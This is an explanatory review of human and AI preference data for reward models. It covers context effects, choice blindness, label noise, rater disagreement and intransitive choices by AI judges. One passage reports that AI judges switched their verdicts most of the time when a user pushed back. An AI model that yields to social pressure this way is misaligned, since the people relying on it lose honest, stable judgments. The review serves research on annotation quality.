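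### Three context effects

*A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) uses the example of two cars. Car A costs $25,000 and gets 35 miles per gallon, and car B costs $20,000 and gets 30. The table shows three ways adding another car could make A more popular relative to B.

| Effect | Third car | Relation to A and B |
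|---|---|---|
| Similarity | $19,500, 29.5 mpg | Very similar to B |
| Attraction | $26,000, 34 mpg | Worse than A on both attributes |
| Compromise | $30,000, 40 mpg | More extreme than A, which becomes the middle option |

Elimination by aspects explains the similarity effect. Trueblood and colleagues tested this effect by asking people which of three rectangles had the largest area. Two of the rectangles stayed the same, and the third resembled one or the other. Without a context effect, the original rectangle that the third did not resemble should receive an average of 50% of the choices that go to the original two. Katsimpokis and colleagues estimate that it received between 50.8% and 58.2%. The question has a correct answer, so the effect can arise even when the choice is not a matter of taste.

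In the attraction effect, by contrast, a new option helps the one it resembles. Huber and colleagues had 153 business students choose among cars, beers, restaurants and other products, each described by two attributes. In each set, the target was better on one attribute and the competitor on the other. The decoy was worse than the target but at least as good as the competitor on one attribute. Without a decoy, 44% of students chose one of the cars, but 66% of another group chose it when a decoy made it the target. Elimination by aspects can't explain this increase, because it satisfies regularity.

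Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. In this comparison, the decoys raised the targets' share only from 53% to 56%. Huber and colleagues think the effect was smaller because students repeated their earlier answers.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed the compromise effect. Someone who can't decide whether price or fuel efficiency matters more may find the middle option the easiest to defend. Both the attraction and compromise effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others, as annotators sometimes must. In a later experiment, 48 people chose among consumer products, such as notebook computers, that differed in features such as weight and battery life. Katsimpokis and colleagues estimate that the middle option received 53.8% to 63.1% of the choices that went to either it or its original rival.

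### Disputes over size and measurement

Some published context effects came from a mistake in averaging. Suppose a third car is meant to favor car A in one set of choices and car B in another. Someone chooses A 30 times and B 20 times in the first set, then A 15 times and B 10 times in the second. Car A gets 60% both times, so the third car made no difference. The target, meaning the car that the third one should favor, has a share of 60% in the first set and 40% in the second, which averages to 50%. But many researchers pooled the choices before calculating the target's share. That gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, which looks like a small context effect.

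Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalyzed five studies with the corrected average and a Bayesian model that allows people to differ. The table gives their 95% intervals for the target's share. An interval entirely above 50% supports the effect.

| Task | Attraction | Compromise | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 59.9–65.9% | 53.8–63.1% | 49.0–58.7% |
| Consumer products, replication | 58.2–64.4% | 50.1–57.9% | 47.7–55.4% |
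| Another preference task | 49.9–54.6% | 48.0–52.5% | 46.6–51.4% |
| Likeliest murderer among suspects | 53.8–61.7% | 49.7–59.5% | 47.5–56.2% |
| Largest rectangle | 50.6–55.6% | 48.1–56.4% | 50.8–58.2% |

Four studies support the attraction effect, two support the compromise effect and one supports the similarity effect. With pooled data, three studies would have supported the similarity effect.

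An average near 50% can hide strong effects in individuals. In the replication with 134 participants choosing consumer products, the compromise and similarity effects correlated at −0.77 across people. Those who showed one effect strongly tended to show little of the other, or its reverse. Averaging can also create an apparent context effect when researchers combine the choices of people with stable but different priorities.

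Molter, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, reduced this problem by adjusting gambles until each of 40 people liked the main options about equally. The target's average share was 56% for attraction (interval 51% to 60%) and 53% for compromise (interval included 50%). Nine people had attraction shares above 70%. The group's choices also violated regularity. People chose the first gamble 60% of the time when the decoy favored it and the second 53% of the time when the decoy favored that one. Under regularity, people must choose each gamble at least as often without the decoy, so the two shares would have to total at least 113%, which is impossible.

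All these experiments used simple options, and the attraction effect often disappears with more realistic ones. Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported in 2014 that it usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photo of a hotel room instead of reading a quality rating. In 2021, Trendl and colleagues found no effect with real movies. *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli* (2023) cites both studies as casting doubt on the effect's scope. *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, a reply to Frederick and colleagues, argues that their results are unsurprising because people may not notice that one option is worse than another or may care more about something else. It also argues that well-designed studies often find the effect, especially when price is an attribute.

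Both sides' arguments suggest that attraction effects are weak among long chatbot answers, whose qualities aren't given as numbers. The most likely exception is a near-copy of another answer that contains an obvious mistake. Noguchi and Stewart also report that all three effects weaken when people have little time, as paid annotators often do.

### How context could enter preference data

A rater who sees one pair at a time has no third option on the screen. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses, so at least two others were present whenever they put one response above another. But they first scored each response individually from 1 to 7, which may have weakened any context effects by encouraging a separate impression of each.

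A context effect within a single ranking can't produce a cycle, because rankings are transitive, but it would shift the scores. Suppose labelers would split evenly between A and B alone but rank A higher 56% of the time when a flawed copy of A is in the set, an effect as large as Molter and colleagues found with gambles. A Bradley-Terry fit to these comparisons puts A 0.24 points above B. With the KL penalty's β at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of writing A instead of B are then about 11 times the starting model's.

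Such shifts could cancel out if flawed copies appeared equally often alongside every kind of response. They would be more likely to add up if the language model tended to write several versions of an answer in one style, some clearly worse than others. If the versions were equally good, the similarity effect could instead put that style at a disadvantage.

Earlier comparisons can also serve as context. Noguchi and Stewart describe an experiment in which shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between £0.50 and £1.50, the more likely the shopper was to choose the larger prize. In their account, people judge an amount by how often it beats other amounts they have in mind, so prices between the two prizes make the prizes seem further apart. By the same logic, an annotator who has just read ten careless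 answers might judge the next one differently from one who has just read ten careful answers. This could affect paired data even if each screen showed only two responses.

AI judges can also be sensitive to decoys when they compare several options at once. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. In one task, nurse A had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while nurse B had six and three. The decoy had two and five, which made it worse than A on both. The researchers averaged over all orders of presentation because order strongly affected the models' choices.

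Across six occupations, the decoy raised the target's chances of being chosen in every case with GPT-3.5 and in all but one with GPT-4. The effect was larger on average with GPT-4, and warning the models about decoys didn't remove it. Both models are now several generations old, so the result is better evidence that a judge can have this bias than that current judges do.

### A choice model with context terms

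Instead of treating context as noise, a model can include it in the score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write the utility of option j in a set S as

uⱼ(S) = vⱼ + Σ vⱼ(k) + Σ vⱼ(k, l) + …

Here vⱼ is option j's base value, vⱼ(k) is the change when option k is also available, and vⱼ(k, l) is the additional change when k and l are both available. The probability of choosing j is e^uⱼ(S) divided by the sum of that expression over all options in S. If every context term is zero, this is Luce's rule. A positive vⱼ(k) for a decoy k produces an attraction effect, and a negative vⱼ(k) for a similar option k produces a similarity effect. The compromise effect requires a positive vⱼ(k, l), where k and l are the two extremes.

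One of their tests uses invented market shares for soft drinks. Coke and 7-Up split the market evenly when they are the only choices. When Pepsi is added, Pepsi gets 49%, Coke 1% and 7-Up 50%. Adding Pepsi lowers the log odds of Coke against 7-Up from 0 to about −3.9. The fitted model recovered this pattern from simulated choices.

The DeepHalo network builds a summary of all the options in the set and uses it to adjust its representation of each one. Adding layers allows more options to act jointly, so a researcher can limit the complexity of the context effects by limiting the number of layers. On data about shopping trips in the San Francisco area, Luce's rule gave the traveler's actual choice a typical probability of 18%, and DeepHalo gave it 22%. Allowing more than two other options to act jointly made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on travel and hotel choices,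 not on choices between texts.

Pairwise data alone could not support such a model. With a separate context term for every pair, it could fit any choice probabilities, including cyclic ones, and nobody could tell a context effect from an ordinary preference. Rankings or choices from larger sets would help, although these identify only how context changes one option relative to another. A developer would also have to decide which other responses to assume are present when scoring a new one.

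### Choosing and pricing

People's preference between the same two options can reverse when the type of question changes. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave people pairs of gambles with similar expected values. In one pair, the safer gamble had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier one had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often chose the safer gamble but demanded a higher price to give up the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble.

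A common explanation is that setting a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. A single scale can't reproduce both the order implied by prices and the order implied by choices, and neither task is obviously the right one. A reward model trained on comparisons may therefore accurately describe how raters compare responses but not how they would rate them individually.

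### Choice blindness among annotators

If people partly construct their preferences while answering, they may not notice when someone misreports their choice to them. In the original experiments on this "choice blindness," people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made.

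In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Bai and colleagues built at Anthropic. After half of the choices, a new page showed one response, labeled as the one the worker had selected, and asked why it was better. For each worker, four of these pages showed the response the worker had rejected. The pages did not show the other response or the letter the worker had clicked.

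The workers reported 18 of the 200 swaps, a miss rate of 91%, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of their swaps. Wu's interval for the miss rate, 86% to 94%, is calculated as if the trials were independent, but each worker contributed four, so the true uncertainty is larger. AI raters sorted the written reasons by what each reason referred to.

| Worker's explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
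| Reported the swap | 9% |
| Described the response the worker had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the response on the page | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

One worker chose an answer explaining why the planet Venus was associated with Lucifer. The page then showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate. More than a third of the explanations, however, still described the original choice. Nine workers reported no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward.

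Failing to report a swap doesn't show that the original choice was random. A worker might have had a good reason for the choice and forgotten which text it applied to, or noticed the change and assumed that the website was right. The workers whose explanations matched their original choice evidently remembered something of it. The 21% who defended the substitute are better evidence that people can invent reasons for a preference they didn't express, though even they may have preferred their original choice when they saw both responses.

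The 91% finding is more directly a warning about written explanations, which a developer might otherwise use to check whether a choice was genuine. It is not an error rate for preference labels, because in ordinary annotation the website saves the choice when the worker clicks and nobody swaps it afterward. For future work, Wu proposes repeating pairs to measure how stable the choices are.

Wu also tested 15 AI judges by calmly telling them that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its original choice contained no reasoning, so it had apparently been checking the claim against its own earlier text. Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the user disagreed and asked for reconsideration, the median model changed its choice 91%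 of the time, among the 13 models with a valid test.

### Why accuracy can hide wrong labels

In the last experiment, Wu tested the effect of having many wrong stored labels, whatever the cause. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random in HH-RLHF's 160,800 comparisons, trained reward models on the results, and tested them on unaltered comparisons. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong for a small network and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy barely changed at first. For the small network, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

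This is largely what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If raters prefer A to B with probability p, and someone reverses a fraction s of the labels, A wins in the stored data with probability

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

This stays above 50% whenever p is above 50% and s is below 50%. With p at 80% and 30% of labels reversed, A still wins 62% of the time. The ideal score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but A keeps the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Random reversals therefore don't harm best-of-N sampling if the reward model learns the new probabilities perfectly. They affect RLHF with a KL penalty, however, and no value of β fully corrects this, because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones.

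Real reward models are trained on limited data, so wrong labels also change how they rank responses. With 10% of labels reversed, the small network ranked 11% of test pairs differently from its counterpart trained on clean labels. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two networks trained on clean labels would also rank some pairs differently, so the reversed labels did not cause all of these changes.

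Errors on close calls did more harm than errors on clear cases. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small network's order changed in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the pairs with the largest gaps. This probably overstates the harm from unsure raters, because Wu reversed every close call and unsure raters would get some of them right.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selections with the clean model. The benefit of this selection shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The selected responses' scores from every reward model still rose with the number of responses available. This is unavoidable, since even the highest of 64 random numbers tends to be higher than a single random number.

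Statistical tests that compare several trained models could detect errors in as few as 10% of labels, but developers rarely train the extra models or have a clean dataset for reference. Wu cites a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

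## What preference datasets show about human and AI raters

Unlike the laboratory experiments, most preference datasets have only one or a few judgments of each pair, often from different people, so they can't show whether an individual rater's choices are transitive. They are better at showing how often raters agree and what they disagree about.

### Which datasets can reveal a cycle

As in the laboratory, a cycle can appear among three responses only if raters have judged all three pairs, and it is evidence about an individual rater only if that person judged every pair.

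| Dataset | Judgments | Could a cycle appear? |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | One person chooses between two responses | No, there is no third response |
| MultiPref | Four people compare two responses | Not from one pair alone |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five people score each response from 1 to 5 | No, scores always form an order |
| SHP-2 | Forum users vote on comments | No, vote totals always form an order |
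| MT-Bench | People compare responses from six language models | Yes, at least for the group |
| Chatbot Arena | One visitor compares two models' responses | Only between models, across many prompts and visitors |

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million comparisons of long answers, and its largest source is SHP-2. SHP-2 takes its labels from Reddit and Stack Exchange, counting one comment as better than another if it was posted later but has a higher vote total. These totals can't form a cycle, even if the voters' majority preferences would form one in direct comparisons.

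MT-Bench comes closest to what a test would need. It has 160 prompts with six responses each, which makes 2,400 possible pairs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts 1,814 pairs with human judgments. If these are all different pairs, at least 856 of the 3,200 possible triads have human judgments for all three pairs, because each of the 586 missing pairs belongs to only four triads.

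Data cleaning can also remove evidence of cyclic preferences. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, corrects labels or gives them less weight when they form cycles that contradict a reference reward model. Other datasets contain cycles by design. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds cyclic test sets by switching criteria between pairs, for instance from honesty to helpfulness, so these sets don't show how often raters' preferences form cycles.

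### Agreement with others and with oneself

Agreement between people varies a lot with the task. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 samples. AI annotators agreed with one another on more than 90%, though AI models can share biases.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found much less agreement in two datasets built largely from real users' requests. Weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with the most disagreement, so anyone using that version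 would underestimate how much its raters disagreed.

These findings are all about groups. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of individuals, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. If every change was a reversal, Birnbaum's true-and-error model implies an error rate of 20%. The real rate may be lower, because some people may have switched to "about the same." With so few comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by ten points.

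Even so, the result suggests that noise alone could explain much of the disagreement between people, since two people with identical preferences and a 20% error rate each would also agree only 68% of the time. The people in this test were less consistent when their first preference was slight, as a model with a single noisy scale predicts.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause. A disagreement could have several causes. The table shows the most common ones.

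| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

In one case, the prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other imitated the server's command line. The user could have wanted either.

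Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not annotators' mistakes. Their sorting of the disagreements makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and agreed only moderately with one another (kappa was just under 0.6). When two responses differ in length, annotators may disagree because they have firm, opposite tastes, or because each of them would choose differently on another day. Asking them for their reasons might not settle which, given the experiments on choice blindness.

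Whatever the cause, reward models' scores often don't reflect the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured the chance of winning that each model assigned to the response it scored higher. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a widely used reward model at the time, that chance averaged 84% when the annotators agreed on a preference and 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie.

Training on majority labels made this overconfidence worse. On ties, a smaller model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the response it scored higher a 66% probability of being preferred, compared with 58% for a model trained on every annotator's label. Both kinds of model were about as decisive on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs with broad agreement. A reward model trained on every label can in theory learn that raters split evenly on a pair, but for a new pair it has to predict from the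 text alone that raters will disagree.

### Do raters have a preference to report?

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotations into four types and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Type | What happened | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but had to answer | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
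| Measurement artifact | The task went wrong, for example because the rater misread it | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Use it for training |

They propose four consistency checks: asking the same question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing a rater's answers to different questions about the same value. Few datasets allow such checks, since raters seldom see the same response twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two that do, PRISM and PluriHarms, which both contain numerical scores from individual raters.

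PRISM contains 683 cases where one person scored two nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median annotator was inconsistent in 56% of their cases, so the annotators with the most cases must have been more consistent than the rest.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, the response and the language model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

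The researchers classified only inconsistent scores, so these numbers don't mean that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes. They also separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences partly by content. A greeting gives people little basis for a preference, so inconsistent scores for greetings count as non-attitudes almost by definition. Someone whose scores drift from day to day might still choose the same response each time in a paired comparison.

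PluriHarms tests how wording affects harm ratings. One hundred people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Because there were only three pairs, the 17% depends heavily on whether raters also saw the prompts in each pair as equivalent.

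Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with average harm rating. Removing the most inconsistent annotators therefore also removes many of the lenient ones, which explains how it could reverse the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

Part of that correlation may come from the scale itself. Someone who rates every dangerous-sounding prompt near 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. The reversed verdicts therefore show that filtering can change what a group appears to believe, but not that it makes the verdicts more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this filtering improves reward models. They also found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological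 traits explained little of their inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

### Several meanings of "helpful"

A rater can pass every consistency check and still answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups of people. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful," which could mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

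Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have just lost their job. One response explains unemployment benefits, another offers comfort, and the third gives a plan for the next week. Three annotators could each have a different favorite and be perfectly reliable, choosing it every time. Depending on their second choices, a majority could prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A scalar reward trained on their choices would mix information, comfort and planning in proportions that depend on who was in the annotator pool.

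The right solution depends on why people disagree. If annotators value different things, a developer might train separate reward models for different users. If they only interpret the instructions differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions, for example to ask separately about information, support and practical steps. Psychometricians look for such problems with tests of differential item functioning, which check whether people from different groups answer a question differently even when they are similar on the trait it measures. These tests require several questions about each trait and information about the annotators. Interviewing people about how they understood the question can also help.

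### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

An AI judge can easily compare every pair among three responses, so researchers can directly measure how often its preferences form a cycle. Jahan and colleagues asked three language models which answer to a question humans would prefer. They report cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

How to interpret these rates depends on which triads are counted. Jahan and colleagues treat a triad as testable only if the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B beats both A and C, the choice between A and C can't create a cycle. If the rates are shares of testable triads, as this definition suggests, a judge choosing at random would produce cycles in 50% of them, compared with 25% of all triads. With responses in random order, the three rates would correspond to cycles in only about 2%,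 4% and 6% of all triads.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found intransitive choices in 10.8% of UltraFeedback samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the judge, and in 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version. They counted any case where the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C, which could include ties between A and C, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable. Stronger judges have since replaced these models.

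Cycles matter when developers rank models by comparing each with a fixed baseline. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With C as the baseline, B wins and A loses, so B ranks above A even though the judge prefers A in a direct comparison. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Xu and colleagues that AI judges' rankings depend on the baseline.

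None of these rates applies to humans. Jahan and colleagues didn't calculate a rate for their human labels, most of which come from vote totals and so couldn't form cycles.

### One ordering or several?

Chawla and colleagues asked whether a single noisy scale could explain an AI model's inconsistent choices. They gave seven models four tasks, each with 50 items: choosing the funnier joke, the city with the larger population, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model repeatedly judged all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four wordings of the instructions and both display orders.

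Their test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over C 62% of the time when the condition requires at least 70%, the shortfall is 8 percentage points. They averaged these shortfalls over all triads. They then fitted a curve in which the chance of winning can only rise with the gap between two items' Borda scores, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it to check whether the average shortfall in the real data was larger than chance would produce.

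It nearly always was, even when they analyzed each wording and display order separately. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for one model on city populations to 9 points for another on the Moral Machine. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

This is good evidence against the standard reward model's assumption of a single scale with equal noise for every item. It is weaker evidence against a single ordering, because unequal noise can also violate strong stochastic transitivity. The test also uses gaps in Borda scores to approximate gaps in the hidden scores. This approximation works best when the scores are close together, so the smallest excesses are weak evidence.

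As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture Bradley-Terry model. For each comparison, the AI model draws one of up to five orderings, with probability πₖ for ordering k. It then flips a coin with probability αₖ and otherwise follows that ordering's own Bradley-Terry scores, θ. The overall choice probability is

P(i≻j) = Σ πₖ · [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ]

The table shows the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge well.

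| Rater | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| Human votes | 2.6 | – | – | – |

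The human row pools votes from many people, so it describes a population. The largest ordering, with 59% of the weight, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals for being spared. The second, with 26%, roughly reverses this, favoring doctors, executives and people who obey the law, and the third has 15%. A single score for each character would have hidden the second ordering. But the weights are shares of comparisons, not of people, and the pooled votes can't show whether each person followed one ordering throughout.

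An AI model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver 41st in population in its main ordering, but third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. This looks like confusion about a fact, which is how Chawla and colleagues interpret it.

The researchers checked the mixture model by hiding all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry scale. It improved predictions most on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations, even though some models had high counts of orderings there. Counts near five deserve particular caution, because five was the maximum allowed and the method became unreliable in simulations with five true orderings.

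The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. It needed only one ordering for Gemma 3 12B's choices on half-lives, yet those choices violated strong stochastic transitivity 4 points more than chance. A single set of Bradley-Terry scores can't produce such violations, with or without coin flips. Unequal or correlated noise might. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from multiple orderings.

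### Testing whether any scores fit

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops a formal test of whether scores can explain a set of comparisons under a generalized Thurstone model. In this model, the probability that option i is preferred to option j is P(i≻j) = F(wᵢ − wⱼ), where w is an option's score and F is a link function that the researcher chooses in advance.

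The test splits each pair's comparisons in half. It fits the scores to the first half and uses the second half to estimate how far the true choice probabilities lie from the predictions. If i wins Z of the k comparisons in the second half and the model predicts a probability of F, the pair contributes

Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)) + F² − 2F · Z/k

On average, this equals the squared difference between the true probability and F. Squaring the observed difference would count chance variation as misfit. For example, if i wins 7 of 10 comparisons and the model predicts 60%, the contribution is −0.013, because a gap of 10 percentage points is smaller than chance typically produces in 10 comparisons. The researcher adds up the contributions and rejects the model if the total exceeds 95% of the totals from data simulated from such a model.

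The formula requires at least two comparisons in the second half, so each pair needs at least three in total. A standard preference dataset with one label per pair therefore can't be tested this way.

Makur and Singh applied the test to Chatbot Arena votes, splitting the data at random many times. With about nine of the most frequently compared language models, both the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's Case V fitted well, and the test statistic exceeded the threshold in only around 10% of the splits. With 21 language models, it did so in around 60%. The larger set has more pairs in which the test can detect a misfit, so the increase doesn't show that the fit became much worse.

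The result concerns a population of voters across many prompts, not any one voter. Makur and Singh also recorded which response appeared first, and a generalized Thurstone model has no term for display order. A preference for the first response would therefore count as misfit even if scores explained everything else.

### Ties and correlated models on leaderboards

Leaderboards also collect ties, which the basic Bradley-Terry model can't represent. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, analyzed 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. The leaderboard had treated a tie as half a win for each model. How ties are counted affects the win rates. If voters choose A 30% of the time, B 20% and a tie 50%, A's win rate is 55% with half-wins but 60% if the analyst discards the ties.

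A standard alternative, the Rao-Kupper model from 1967, adds a threshold η. Model A wins with probability σ(gap − η), B wins with probability σ(−gap − η), and the remaining votes are ties. When η is 0.41, two models with equal scores tie 20% of the time, and two models one point apart tie 16% of the time. Under the Rao-Kupper model, every pair with the same gap must have the same tie rate.

Real votes don't follow this pattern closely. Ameli and colleagues found that tie models with a single threshold had errors above 10% on ties. They let the threshold vary between pairs by giving each language model its own tie parameters, which reduced the errors by a factor of about 100. Their preferred version uses 20 such parameters per language model, or 2,580 in all, to describe 3,455 pairs, so a much closer fit is unsurprising. Still, the single threshold's large errors suggest that one score per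 language model doesn't determine how often voters find two of them equally good.

When AI judges compare two responses directly, they can prefer one even if both meet the stated criterion equally well. Tripathi and colleagues gave four AI judges pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style, and told them to judge only how well the responses followed the instructions. The judges declared ties in 2% to 7% of pairs when they compared the responses directly, but gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when they scored each one separately.

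Ameli and colleagues also brought back the unequal and correlated noise from Thurstone's full law. If two models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, the standard deviation of the difference in their performance is small, and a modest gap in average scores can produce a lopsided win rate. With a gap of 1 and a logistic link, for example, the better model wins 73% of the time if the standard deviation is 1, but 88% if it is 0.5.

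Allowing for these correlations changed the rankings more than any other choice the researchers made, including how they handled ties. The top models kept stable positions, while many lower-ranked ones moved. The correlations describe how models compare across a population of prompts and voters. They could come from strengths that models share, such as coding, or from groups of voters with similar tastes, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

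## Models that give each response more than one number

Raters who are each consistent can still disagree with one another, and one person's choices can form a cycle. Giving each response several numbers can help with either problem, but a model built for one may not help with the other. Psychologists developed the main models for raters who disagree decades ago, and newer reward models have similar designs.

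| Psychometric model | What varies between raters | Similar reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfolding | The ideal amount of each quality | Rater-specific rewards |
| Vector model | The weight on each quality | Multi-attribute rewards with personal weights |
| Random effects | Lasting deviations from the average scores | Distributional rewards |
| Mixture | The rater's type, with its own scores | A separate reward or policy for each type |

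### Ideal points and attribute weights

Around 1950, the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that each rater has an ideal point on a scale and prefers whichever of two options is closer to it. Suppose three responses have 100, 200 and 400 words, and raters differ only in the length they like best.

| Ideal length | Ranking of the responses |
|---|---|
| Under 150 words | 100, 200, 400 |
| 150 to 250 | 200, 100, 400 |
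| 250 to 300 | 200, 400, 100 |
| Over 300 | 400, 200, 100 |

Folding the scale at a rater's ideal point gives that rater's ranking. Coombs called his method unfolding because the researcher starts with the rankings and works back to the scale. Nobody in this example ranks the 200-word response last, so only four of the six possible rankings occur. On each pair, most raters prefer the same response as the rater with the median ideal length, so the majority preferences can't form a cycle, although they can with two or more qualities.

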